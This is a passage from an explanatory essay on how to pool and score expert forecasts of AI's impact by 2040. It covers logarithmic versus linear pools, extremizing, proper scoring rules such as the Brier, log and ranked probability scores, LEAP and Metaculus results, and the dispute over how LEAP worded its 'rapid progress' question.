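In the linear pool, the probability of a level depends only on the probabilities people gave that level. If the form merged the lowest and middle levels, the highest would still get 35%. In the logarithmic pool, its probability would fall from 31% to 29%, although neither Anna nor Ben had changed their mind. This matters for a scale like the TRS because one survey may list ten levels and another six.

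An advantage of the logarithmic pool over averaging is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose Anna and Ben both learn something that is twice as probable if the highest level is true as it is otherwise. Averaging their updated forecasts gives the highest level 47%, while updating the average of their original forecasts gives it 52%.

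For LEAP, though, the logarithmic pool has a serious practical defect, because a single panelist who writes 0% for level 10 reduces its pooled probability to zero, whatever the others write. FRI could replace zeros with a small number, but the result would then depend on which number it chose. If a fifth of the panel had written 0%, replacing it with 0.01% rather than 0.1% would cut the product for level 10 by more than a third. The same choice would barely change the linear pool.

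*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) gives another argument for simple averages. Krüger measures the distance between two distributions by how much worse a forecaster would expect to score if she reported one but believed the other. With the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between probabilities, the linear pool has the smallest average distance from everyone's forecasts. With the log score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, Neyman and Roughgarden arrive at the logarithmic pool. Someone who considers 1% and 0.1% very different forecasts therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

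### When the average is too cautious

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In 2010 Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that when calibrated forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts is not calibrated. The average is underconfident, by an amount that Krüger relates to the size of the disagreement.

Suppose an event has even odds, and Anna and Ben each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% if their clue points to the event and 20% if it points the other way, and both are calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the average is also 80%, but the event is more likely than that. Both clues are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when both forecasts are 80%, the event happens in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. The average is too low because each person was cautious from having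 only one clue, while together they have two.

*Extremizing* corrects for this by raising the high probabilities in the pooled forecast and lowering the low ones. For example, a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and squaring the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%. With several levels, the surveyor can raise each pooled probability to the same power and rescale the results to total 100%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues reported in 2014 that average forecasts of geopolitical events were more accurate after a correction of this kind.

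Squaring works in the example because the clues are independent. If Anna and Ben had read the same article, 80% would already be right and extremizing would make it worse. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of several tests for one disease. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the results as independent will become too sure. Extremizing also assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. People are often overconfident, and extremizing would restore any overconfidence that averaging had corrected.

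LEAP's panelists have probably read many of the same papers and benchmark results, so the panel has far fewer independent pieces of evidence than members. No one can use past results to find the right power for a question that FRI doesn't plan to resolve. The choice of power matters, since a power of 1.5 would raise the probability of level 8 in the example distribution from 35% to 44% and reduce that of level 10 from 11% to 8%. FRI publishes the plain average, which seems safer.

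### Disagreement and uncertainty

A pooled forecast of (35, 30, 35) doesn't show whether the forecasters are individually unsure or are certain of different levels. It could come from a hundred people who each give exactly those probabilities, or from 35 people who are certain of the lowest level, 30 who are certain of the middle one and 35 who are certain of the highest.

To separate the two, statisticians use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

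variance of the pool = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' means

If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, Anna's forecast has a mean of 1.5 and Ben's has a mean of 2.5, each with a variance of 0.45. The variance between their means is 0.25, so the pool has a variance of 0.70, and disagreement accounts for 36% of it. Krüger shows that other scores allow the same kind of split. With the Brier score, which ignores how far apart the levels are, Anna and Ben's disagreement makes up only 19% of the total, so the share depends partly on the measure.

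Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within each forecaster and 51% to disagreement between them, across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves on which panelists could express uncertainty. Experts disagree widely on some questions. For example, a quarter of them expect drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while another quarter expect those drugs to earn less than 10% of it.

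A minister who picked one expert and ignored the rest would still face about half of the variance, on average, and would lose a benefit of pooling. In the example, the averaged distribution's Brier score is better than the mean of Anna's and Ben's scores by 0.125, whichever level occurs. Krüger shows that this gain always equals the disagreement term, so a panel whose members all agree gains nothing from averaging. But the averaged distribution may not beat the best member's. If the lowest level occurs, Anna's scores better.

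### LEAP's forecasts for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the TRS question in LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The table combines results from Murphy and colleagues and from FRI. A dash means that FRI's summaries give no figure.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 9 or higher, Wave 1 | 32% | – | 22% |
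| Level 8, Wave 8 | 35% | 34% | – |
| Level 9, Wave 8 | 24% | 23% | – |
| Level 10, Wave 8 | 11% | 8.5% | – |
| Level 9 or higher, Wave 8 | 35% | 31.5% | – |
| Mean level, repeat respondents, Wave 1 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean level, repeat respondents, Wave 8 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Experts and superforecasters now give nearly the same distribution. Both groups consider level 8 the most likely and give about a one-in-three chance of a larger impact. The public expects a smaller impact, and its forecast has barely changed.

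The rise from 32% to 35% could partly reflect changes in who answered. The mean levels are better evidence that people changed their minds because they come from people who took part in both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The level that superforecasters most often considered the most likely changed from level 7 in the first wave (chosen by 38%) to level 8 in the eighth wave (43%). Among the experts, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

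FRI also reports that, over nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. One level is a wide margin, so the 74% figure doesn't necessarily mean that most forecasts were stable. A panelist whose mean rose from 7.2 to 8.1 would be included in it, although she had moved more than four times as far as the average expert. Some of those who moved by more than one level had presumably changed their minds about AI, and others may have read the scale differently the second time. FRI's summary gives no margin of error for the changes, and these figures don't show whether the changes were the right size for nine months of evidence.

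Mean levels also need careful interpretation because the TRS is an *ordinal* scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. To calculate a mean, FRI has to treat every step as equal. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 would produce the experts' rise of 0.20, and so would moving them from level 9 to level 10, but a government would probably react very differently to those two changes.

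Silver's scale is roughly logarithmic, so a mean that treats its levels as equally spaced can reasonably describe the typical size of AI's impact, but it is misleading about the expected impact. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the example distribution's mean level of 8.04 corresponds to 1.1 times the impact of a level 8 technology. The distribution's expected impact, however, is about 14 times that of a level 8 technology, and 80% of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Nobody has established that the steps are tenfold, so the exceedance probabilities are a safer basis for comparison because they depend only on the order of the levels.

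The spring forecasts are still the latest on this question. FRI's summaries of the next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover May to July 2026 and report no new TRS forecast.

### The five worlds on Metaculus

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have been assigning probabilities to Aaronson and Barak's five worlds since January 2024, in a question due to resolve on 1 January 2050. On 4 July 2025, the 230 forecasters on *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave Futurama 27.1%, AI-Dystopia 24.7%, Singularia 20%, Paperclipalypse 16.5% and AI-Fizzle 11.8%. By 7 November 2025, with 245 forecasters, Futurama was at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, which left 26% for the other two worlds together. Metaculus takes a median for each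 option, giving recent forecasts more weight, and rescales the medians to total 100%, so these figures are not a linear pool like LEAP's.

The Metaculus forecasts look far more dramatic than LEAP's. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a total of 88% to the four worlds other than AI-Fizzle. In all four, AI is at least as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, which is one of the examples for level 9. LEAP's experts give only 35% to level 9 or higher.

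The extra decade before the deadline explains some of this, and Metaculus users may expect more from AI. But the lists also differ, because the five worlds include nothing between a disappointment and an industrial revolution. A forecaster who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity has to choose a world that doesn't fit. Any tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed options would widen the gap further. An equal split would put 80% on four of the five worlds, not far from the forecasters' 88%, and 33% on two of the six TRS levels, very close to the experts' 35%, though this may be a coincidence. Still, the difference between 88% and 35% is not a good measure of how much the two groups disagree about AI.

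### What AI researchers expect, and which researchers

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, took place in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. It asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The same question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the size of the increase depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

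People tend to answer in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. The median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of the answers are 10% or higher. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of the answers were 10% or higher. A small shift in opinion near the middle can therefore double the median, so the mean is the better guide to how much opinion changed between the two surveys.

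According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, with answers as high as 100%. The high answers pull the mean well above the median, so the mean is not necessarily the better guide to what a typical researcher believes. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The survey also covered only people who had published in six leading venues. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. Its researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. Sarma and colleagues mention another possible bias, towards people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and the net effect on the answers is unknown.

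Answers from an audience at Harvard University suggest how much selection might matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5%. The Harvard form also offered ranges instead of an empty box, added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and came more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

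Changes in wording had a smaller effect among the researchers. In 2023, AI Impacts used four versions of the question about extinction or similar outcomes, and its *FAQ* reports medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. Asking about concerns instead of probabilities can give a very different impression. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about disinformation.

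Two surveys can agree about one group and disagree about another. Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and Portfolio reports that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public said it would. LEAP asked about the same country and period in spring 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports 57.5% for experts and 42% for the public. The gap between the two public figures seems more likely to come from different answer options, or from a LEAP public panel made up of people willing to fill in long surveys about AI, than from a change in opinion over the roughly 20 months between the surveys.

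## Which scoring rule suits ordered levels of impact?

Panelists who read the same news still give very different distributions, and we have to grade their forecasts to know whose deserve more weight. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Forecasters usually know the formula in advance, so it can influence the forecasts they give. A forecast can be scored only after someone has established which level occurred and, if the forecast is conditional, only if its condition has come true.

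### Paying for honest forecasts

Suppose FRI paid panelists £100 multiplied by the probability they had given to the level that occurred. A panelist who believes the example distribution and reports it would earn £35 if level 8 occurs, £24 if level 9 occurs, and £23.90 on average over all six levels. She could raise her average to £35 by overstating her confidence and writing 100% for level 8, which would give her a 35% chance of earning £100.

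A rule is *proper* if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something they don't believe. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be a forecaster's true probabilities for K levels, let p be the forecast she reports, and let S(p, k) be its score if level k occurs. When higher scores are better, the rule is proper if, for every possible p,

q₁ × S(q, 1) + q₂ × S(q, 2) + … ≥ q₁ × S(p, 1) + q₂ × S(p, 2) + …

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

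The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the level that occurred:

log score = ln pₖ

If the forecaster reports p instead of q, her expected log score changes by

q₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + q₂ × ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + …

The logarithm of a number x is never greater than x − 1, so this sum is at most (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + …, which is zero because p and q both total 100%. Misreporting therefore lowers her expected score whenever p and q differ on any level.

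For the *Brier score*, lower is better:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + …

Here o is 1 for the level that occurred and 0 for the others. The score a forecaster can expect is

[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …] + [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂) + …].

She has no control over the second bracket, and she can bring the first to zero only by reporting what she believes. The panelist in the example would expect a score of 0.76 from an honest report and 1.30 from putting 100% on level 8.

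The Brier score is similar to the £100 scheme but adds a penalty for concentrating the forecast. If we multiply out the squares, the score becomes 1 − 2pₖ + (p₁² + p₂² + …). The middle term rewards probability on the actual outcome, as the £100 scheme does. The last term is the penalty, which is 0.24 for the example distribution and 1 for a claim of certainty. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describes the same correction for forecasts of continuous quantities.

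Proper rules all have the same geometry, which Neyman presents in a form named after the statistician Leonard Savage. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a rule can be drawn as a curve showing the score an honest forecaster expects at each probability she might hold. If higher scores are better, the curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards like a bowl. Each probability she could report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve from below at that point, and the line's height at her true probability is the score she can expect from that report. These lines never rise above the curve, and the line for her true probability meets it there, so she does best by reporting honestly. Any convex curve gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many to choose from.

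### One outcome, two winners

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed a score for ordered categories, the *ranked probability score* (RPS):

RPS = [(P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + …] ÷ (K − 1)

P₁ is the probability of the lowest level, P₂ the probability of the second level or lower, and so on. For each level, O is 1 if the outcome was at that level or lower, and 0 otherwise. The sum stops at the second-highest level because every outcome is at the highest level or lower. On the TRS this leaves five terms. Each is the squared error on a yes-or-no question, from whether AI reached level 6 or higher to whether it reached level 10. The RPS is the average of the five. Lower scores are better, and the RPS is strictly proper for the same reason the Brier score is.

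Suppose AI reaches level 9 by 2040. We compare two forecasters, A and B, and include the example distribution and an equal split for reference.

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | −1.20 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 35% | 5% | −1.05 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Example distribution | 2% | 8% | 20% | 35% | 24% | 11% | −1.43 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
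| Equal split | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | −1.79 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

B gave 35% to the level that occurred and A gave it 30%, so B has the better log score, and B also has the better Brier score. A wins easily on the RPS, where B does worse than a forecaster who gave every level the same probability. B put half of the probability on levels 5 and 6, which include windshield wipers and video recorders, and gave only a 45% chance to level 8 or higher, compared with A's 90%.

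The Brier score ignores the order of the levels, but it depends on how the form divides them. If the survey had merged levels 5 to 7 into "7 or lower", A's Brier score would still be 0.70 and B's would rise from 0.56 to 0.73, so A would win even though neither forecaster had changed their mind. The longer list helps B because it splits B's misplaced probability into smaller pieces, and the squares of those pieces add up to less than the square of their total. The log scores are the same on both forms.

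### Should a near miss earn credit?

The argument over whether scores should account for distance has mostly concerned football forecasts, where a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In 2012 Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and argued for one forecast in each pair. Of the scores they tried, only the RPS rated their preferred forecast better every time. In the most contentious case, the home team wins. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton favoured the first, partly because it would have been more useful to someone betting against an away win.

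The RPS became perhaps the most popular score for football forecasts. It is conventional enough that *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (Guan and Tung, 2026) uses it for a video game with only two outcomes, where it is the same as the Brier score. Weather forecasters use it too. The European weather centre's AI Weather Quest competition compares each forecast's RPS with that of a forecast based on past climate (ECMWF, *Evaluation System*). AI's impact has no comparable historical record to serve as a baseline, and the obvious substitute, an equal split, depends on how many levels the survey lists.

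Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, argues that scores for medical grading should account for the distance between grades, because mistaking a healthy patient for a severely ill one is worse than mistaking her for a mild case. He trained neural networks to grade heart ultrasound images and photographs of the retina, sorted their predictions by score, and removed the worst ones step by step to see how quickly the rest came to agree with the correct grades. On his summary measure, where higher is better, the RPS reached 14.8 for the heart images, compared with 13.6 for the log score and 13.5 for the Brier score. The RPS also did best on the retina images, but by less (17.8, compared with 17.4 for both other scores). However, his measure of agreement, like the RPS, penalizes distant errors more heavily, so the test was likely to favour the RPS.

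Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects Constantinou and Fenton's whole approach because nobody can tell from one result which of two forecasts was better. Suppose a home win really has a 90% chance. A forecaster who says 100% will beat one who says 90% in nine matches out of ten, but is still the worse forecaster. Similarly, if the example distribution were the true one, A's expected Brier score would be 0.79 and B's would be 0.98, so A is the better forecast even though B wins when level 9 occurs. Wheatcroft says the bettor should add up the probabilities for the bet she has in mind and score the resulting two-way forecast separately.

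His positive argument is for *locality*, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. We learn almost nothing from the outcome about how likely the other outcomes were, so he sees no basis for rewarding probability placed on them. With three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is local. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits this result to José Bernardo's 1979 work.

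Du adds that the RPS doesn't always reward probability near the outcome. He works with its continuous version, which gives the best score when the outcome falls at the median of the forecast, even if the forecaster thought that value impossible. Something similar can happen on the TRS. A forecaster who gives 25% each to levels 6, 7, 9 and 10, and rules out level 8, gets an RPS of 0.125 if level 8 occurs and a worse 0.225 if level 10 occurs.

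The RPS also favours symmetric forecasts. Galdran points out that when the middle of three levels occurs, a forecast of 30, 40 and 30% beats one of 45, 50 and 5%, although the second gave more probability to the outcome. His proposed fix adds up the absolute differences and squares the total, which reverses that result but makes the rule improper. Someone who considers all three levels equally likely would expect to score 0.20 by reporting that belief and 0.17, which is better, by claiming to be certain of the middle level.

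### Wheatcroft's experiments

Wheatcroft tested how quickly each score identifies a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. His first experiment used one of Constantinou and Fenton's pairs of forecasts. For each match, he chose one of the two forecasts at random as the true distribution and drew the result from it. A "perfect" forecaster always reported the true distribution, and an "imperfect" one reported the other forecast. He then measured how often the perfect forecaster had the better average score after a given number of matches.

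The log score was generally best at identifying the perfect forecaster, and the RPS was worst when the two forecasts were similar. In one pair, both forecasts give a home win a 60% chance, but one gives a draw 25% and an away win 15%, while the other reverses those two figures. A rough calculation suggests that the log and Brier scores would need about 105 matches to identify the perfect forecaster 95% of the time here, and the RPS about 170.

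For the second experiment, he converted bookmakers' odds on more than 30,000 English matches into probabilities. He paired each true distribution with one from another match that differed from it by an average of at most 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points per outcome. At the 1- and 2.5-point limits, the log score beat the Brier score, which beat the RPS. At the 5- and 10-point limits, the log score still tended to do significantly better than the other two, which generally did not differ significantly from each other.

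Over a series of matches, the difference between two forecasters' total log scores measures how much more probable the outcomes were under one's forecasts than under the other's. If one of the forecasters is exactly right and we have no idea which, the best anyone can do is pick the one who made the outcomes more probable. No other score could therefore have beaten the log score by much, which makes these results less surprising. Wheatcroft leaves open which score to use when every forecaster is wrong to some degree, as all of LEAP's panelists surely are.

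Proper scores can disagree in that situation. Du compares two forecasts of a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The too-wide forecast has the better expected log score, but the too-narrow one does better on the continuous version of the RPS. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* reports that this version missed important biases in simulated expert estimates, which hints that it detects bias poorly.

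Efficiency also matters less for the TRS, because there will be only one outcome in 2040, and no formula can separate skill from luck using a single result. The log score's advantage would show up over dozens of resolved questions about AI. For the TRS question itself, the usefulness of the forecast matters more. A government that had prepared for level 8 would be at least partly ready for level 9, while one that had expected AI to matter only as much as a better video recorder would not. The log score is therefore a reasonable way to find out who knows most, and the RPS is a reasonable way to judge whose forecast would have been the better guide.

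### How far apart are the levels?

Giving credit for near misses requires a measure of how near they are. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of a distance-sensitive score. One forecast is further from the outcome than another if, on each side of the outcome, it puts at least as much probability beyond every boundary, and more beyond at least one. By this definition, B is not further from level 9 than A is, because A put 20% above level 9 and B put only 5% there. A wins on the RPS because the RPS weights all five boundaries equally, and A's advantage at the lower four outweighs B's at the top.

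Equal weights make sense if each step up the scale matters equally. But on a logarithmic scale, someone who cares about the total size of the impact might weight each boundary in proportion to the gap it spans. With tenfold steps, the weights from bottom to top are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A then scores 0.059 and B scores 0.038, so B wins. B overtakes A when each step multiplies the impact by a little under five, so the judgment between equal and tenfold steps can decide the winner.

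Du compares two wind forecasts using the continuous version of the RPS. For some outcomes, one forecast scores better if we measure wind speed and the other if we measure wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed. The log score ranks the forecasts the same way in both cases. This is a strong argument for using the log score on levels of impact, since their spacing is so uncertain.

Weighted versions of the RPS remain proper as long as the surveyor fixes the weights in advance, because each term is a proper score for its own yes-or-no question. A surveyor who cares most about level 10 should therefore put more weight on the boundary between levels 9 and 10, or score that question separately. Weighting outcomes instead of boundaries would make the score improper. For example, if the surveyor multiplied the log score by ten when level 10 occurred, a forecaster who believed the example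 distribution would get her best expected score by reporting 55% for level 10 rather than 11%. The 55% comes from multiplying that level's probability by ten and then rescaling the total to 100%.

Even then, squared errors differ little between small probabilities. If level 10 occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a squared error of 0.980 on that question, and one who gave it 0.1% has 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Suppose a government has an emergency project that is worthwhile only if the chance of level 10 is above 1 in 200. It should go ahead at 1% but not at 0.1%, so the log score suits it much better.

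The RPS doesn't apply to unordered lists such as Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. But a forecaster who expected Futurama and got AI-Dystopia was right about the technology, and might deserve some credit for that. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs proper scores for categories with any pattern of links between them, which could allow such partial credit, though someone would have to decide which worlds to link.

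### The price of writing 0%

A forecaster who gives 0% to the level that occurs gets a log score of minus infinity, and her average stays at minus infinity however well she forecasts later. A gave 0% to levels 5 and 6, so A would have a 10% chance of this score if the example distribution were the true one. The penalty is logical, because a bettor who staked everything on those levels being impossible would be ruined if one occurred. But it is also harsh on a panelist who believed the chance was 0.3% and rounded it to 0 for simplicity.

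Replacing zeros with a tiny number is as arbitrary here as in the logarithmic pool. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, uses 10⁻¹⁵, which changes a score of minus infinity to −34.5. A floor of 0.1% would make it −6.9. The paper also reports the Brier score because that score needs no such adjustment.

A high floor can also make the rule improper. Suppose the surveyor counts anything below 1% as 1%, and a panelist believes that level 5 has a 2% chance. If she enters 0%, it still counts as 1%, and she can spread those two percentage points over the other levels. Her expected score is then about 0.006 higher than if she had reported her true beliefs. It's better to build the minimum into the form, so that forecasters must enter at least, say, 0.1% for every level and the total must still be 100%.

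The Brier score avoids the problem because it can never be worse than 2. This limit protects careless panelists, but it also means that a panelist who rules out a scenario that then happens scores only slightly worse than one who called it very unlikely.

### Prizes for the top few

A proper rule encourages honesty only if the reward rises linearly with the score, but most competitions give prizes only to the highest-ranked forecasters. Suppose 100 panelists all believe the example distribution, and the best Brier score on this one question wins a prize. If everybody is honest, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning. A panelist who moves one percentage point from level 5 to level 8 will beat all the others if level 8 occurs, so her chance rises to 35%. A rival can then beat her in that case by putting 40% on level 8, or exaggerate level 9 and have a 24% chance of winning alone. The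 forecasts become more extreme even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this incentive to misreport in 2007. Jens Witkowski and colleagues, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), note that such misreporting also occurs in real competitions. Organisers understandably rank forecasters anyway, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments.

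As a remedy, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each starts at 50% and gains or loses half of the difference between their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If level 9 occurs, A's and B's Brier scores convert to 0.65 and 0.72 on that scale, so B has a 53.5% chance of the prize and A has 46.5%. A forecaster's chance now rises linearly with her score, so exaggeration no longer helps. When there are many questions, the organisers hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The drawback is that the most accurate forecaster may win nothing. Raja and colleagues prefer to reward everyone who contributes. In their market, forecasters stake money on their forecasts, and their payoffs depend on how their scores compare.

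### What LEAP and Metaculus use

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities. For numerical questions, Murphy and colleagues score percentiles with a rule that penalizes errors more in one direction than in the other, and single estimates by their squared error. All three rules are proper. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys regardless of accuracy, and can win additional prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large prizes for top performers can lead to more extreme forecasts. Spreading prizes over many questions should weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who does so on every question will usually be wrong on some.

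Metaculus uses logarithmic scores. For a question with K options, its baseline score is 100 × (1 + ln pₖ ÷ ln K), so an equal split earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A would get 33 and B would get 41. Its peer score compares a forecaster's log score with those of the other participants. Metaculus doesn't accept 0% as a forecast, which keeps every score finite.

FRI's choice of the Brier score is sensible for a panel of several hundred people who answer all kinds of questions, sometimes in a hurry, because one careless zero can't outweigh a year of good forecasts. The log score is better for finding the best forecasters over many resolved questions, as long as the form enforces a minimum probability. It is also the safest rule when small probabilities matter or people can't agree on the distances between levels.

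For a single TRS forecast, the RPS shows how far off the forecaster was, which neither of the other two scores does. A surveyor who uses it should publish the weights before anyone forecasts, and should report the five squared errors as well as their average. For "level 8 or higher", A's squared error is 0.01 and B's is 0.30, so a ministry planning for broad disruption would have done far better with A. For level 10, A's squared error is 0.04 and B's is 0.0025. The government considering a £1 billion emergency capacity, which breaks even if the probability of level 10 is just under 7%, would have built it on A's forecast of 20% and saved the money on B's forecast of 5%.

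## How can a forecast be scored when nobody can settle which level was reached?

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but no measurement will show in 2040 whether AI's impact was at level 8 or level 9. The people running the survey can leave the question unscored, have people vote on the outcome later, or score each forecaster against the others' answers.

LEAP does not score forecasts on its TRS question. Murphy and colleagues consider the question "inherently subjective", ask panelists for their true beliefs, and offer ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful and informative explanations. Panelists therefore gain nothing by exaggerating a probability or by getting it right.

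LEAP plans a vote on which of its three scenarios of AI capabilities (slow, moderate or rapid progress) best matches the situation at the end of 2030. FRI will put the choice to the panel that December, or to another panel with a similar mix of experts. Forecasters predict what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario. In LEAP's first wave, experts expected on average that 28% would choose "slow" and 23% would choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The median answer for "rapid" was 20%, and it was still 20% when LEAP asked again in February 2026.

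### What did the 23% mean?

When FRI published the first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that FRI had asked for a share of votes, which isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. One of the report's authors initially defended the wording, arguing that the panel's vote stands in for the outcome.

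The pseudonymous blogger titotal then took up the argument. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), titotal distinguishes three questions:

- How probable is rapid progress?
- How probable is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Panelists answered the question about shares, but a footnote in the report described it as a question about the probability of the panel's choice. The main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

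An adapted version of titotal's example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 to choose it even if progress isn't. If FRI scores her answer by squared error, her best answer is the average she expects:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21 panelists, or 37%

If FRI uses absolute error, her best answer is the median of what she expects, which is 13 panelists, or 23%. This equals the 23% chance she gives rapid progress only by coincidence, since she would also answer 13 if she put that chance at 5% or 45%.

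According to titotal, FRI uses squared error here. A reader therefore can't recover a panelist's belief from her answer without knowing how she expects the panel to vote in each case. The table shows what an answer of 23% could mean.

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 10% | 17% |
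| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 86% | 23% | almost 0% |

Bouchard asked what someone should answer if she sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI capabilities by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. The panel would be unanimous either way, so her best answer for the explosion is 51% if scored by squared error and 100% if scored by absolute error. Few people filling in a long survey would work this out. The three scenarios take up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering with a probability. If others did the same, the average mixes two different quantities that nobody can now separate.

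FRI corrected its announcement in late November and the report soon afterwards. In both, it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new wording matches the question that was asked, though some panelists may have had something else in mind.

Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, and his colleague Connacher Murphy also told titotal that FRI asked about the panel because it can observe a vote, and so can measure and reward accuracy, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger added that the question separates a forecaster's own opinion from that of the experts as a group, so a panelist who will call the world "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will choose. In titotal's view, one number can't separate the two, because an answer of 50% could come from someone who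 sees even odds of rapid progress and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

Karger didn't think the point greatly affected the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the other results still stood. The dispute concerned one of 18 questions, but it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and newspapers are more likely to quote a forecast about that than one about electricity use.

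titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a scorable question about the panel. The scorable question could also come much closer to what people want to know. If FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid", the panelist in the example could answer with her own probability of 23%, because 49 is more than half of 57 and 13 is less. Her answer would differ from her belief only if she thought the majority might be wrong. For example, if she sees a 90% chance that the majority will recognise rapid progress and a 20% chance that it will see rapid progress where there is none, she should answer 36% instead of 23%.

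### Is "slow progress" too fast?

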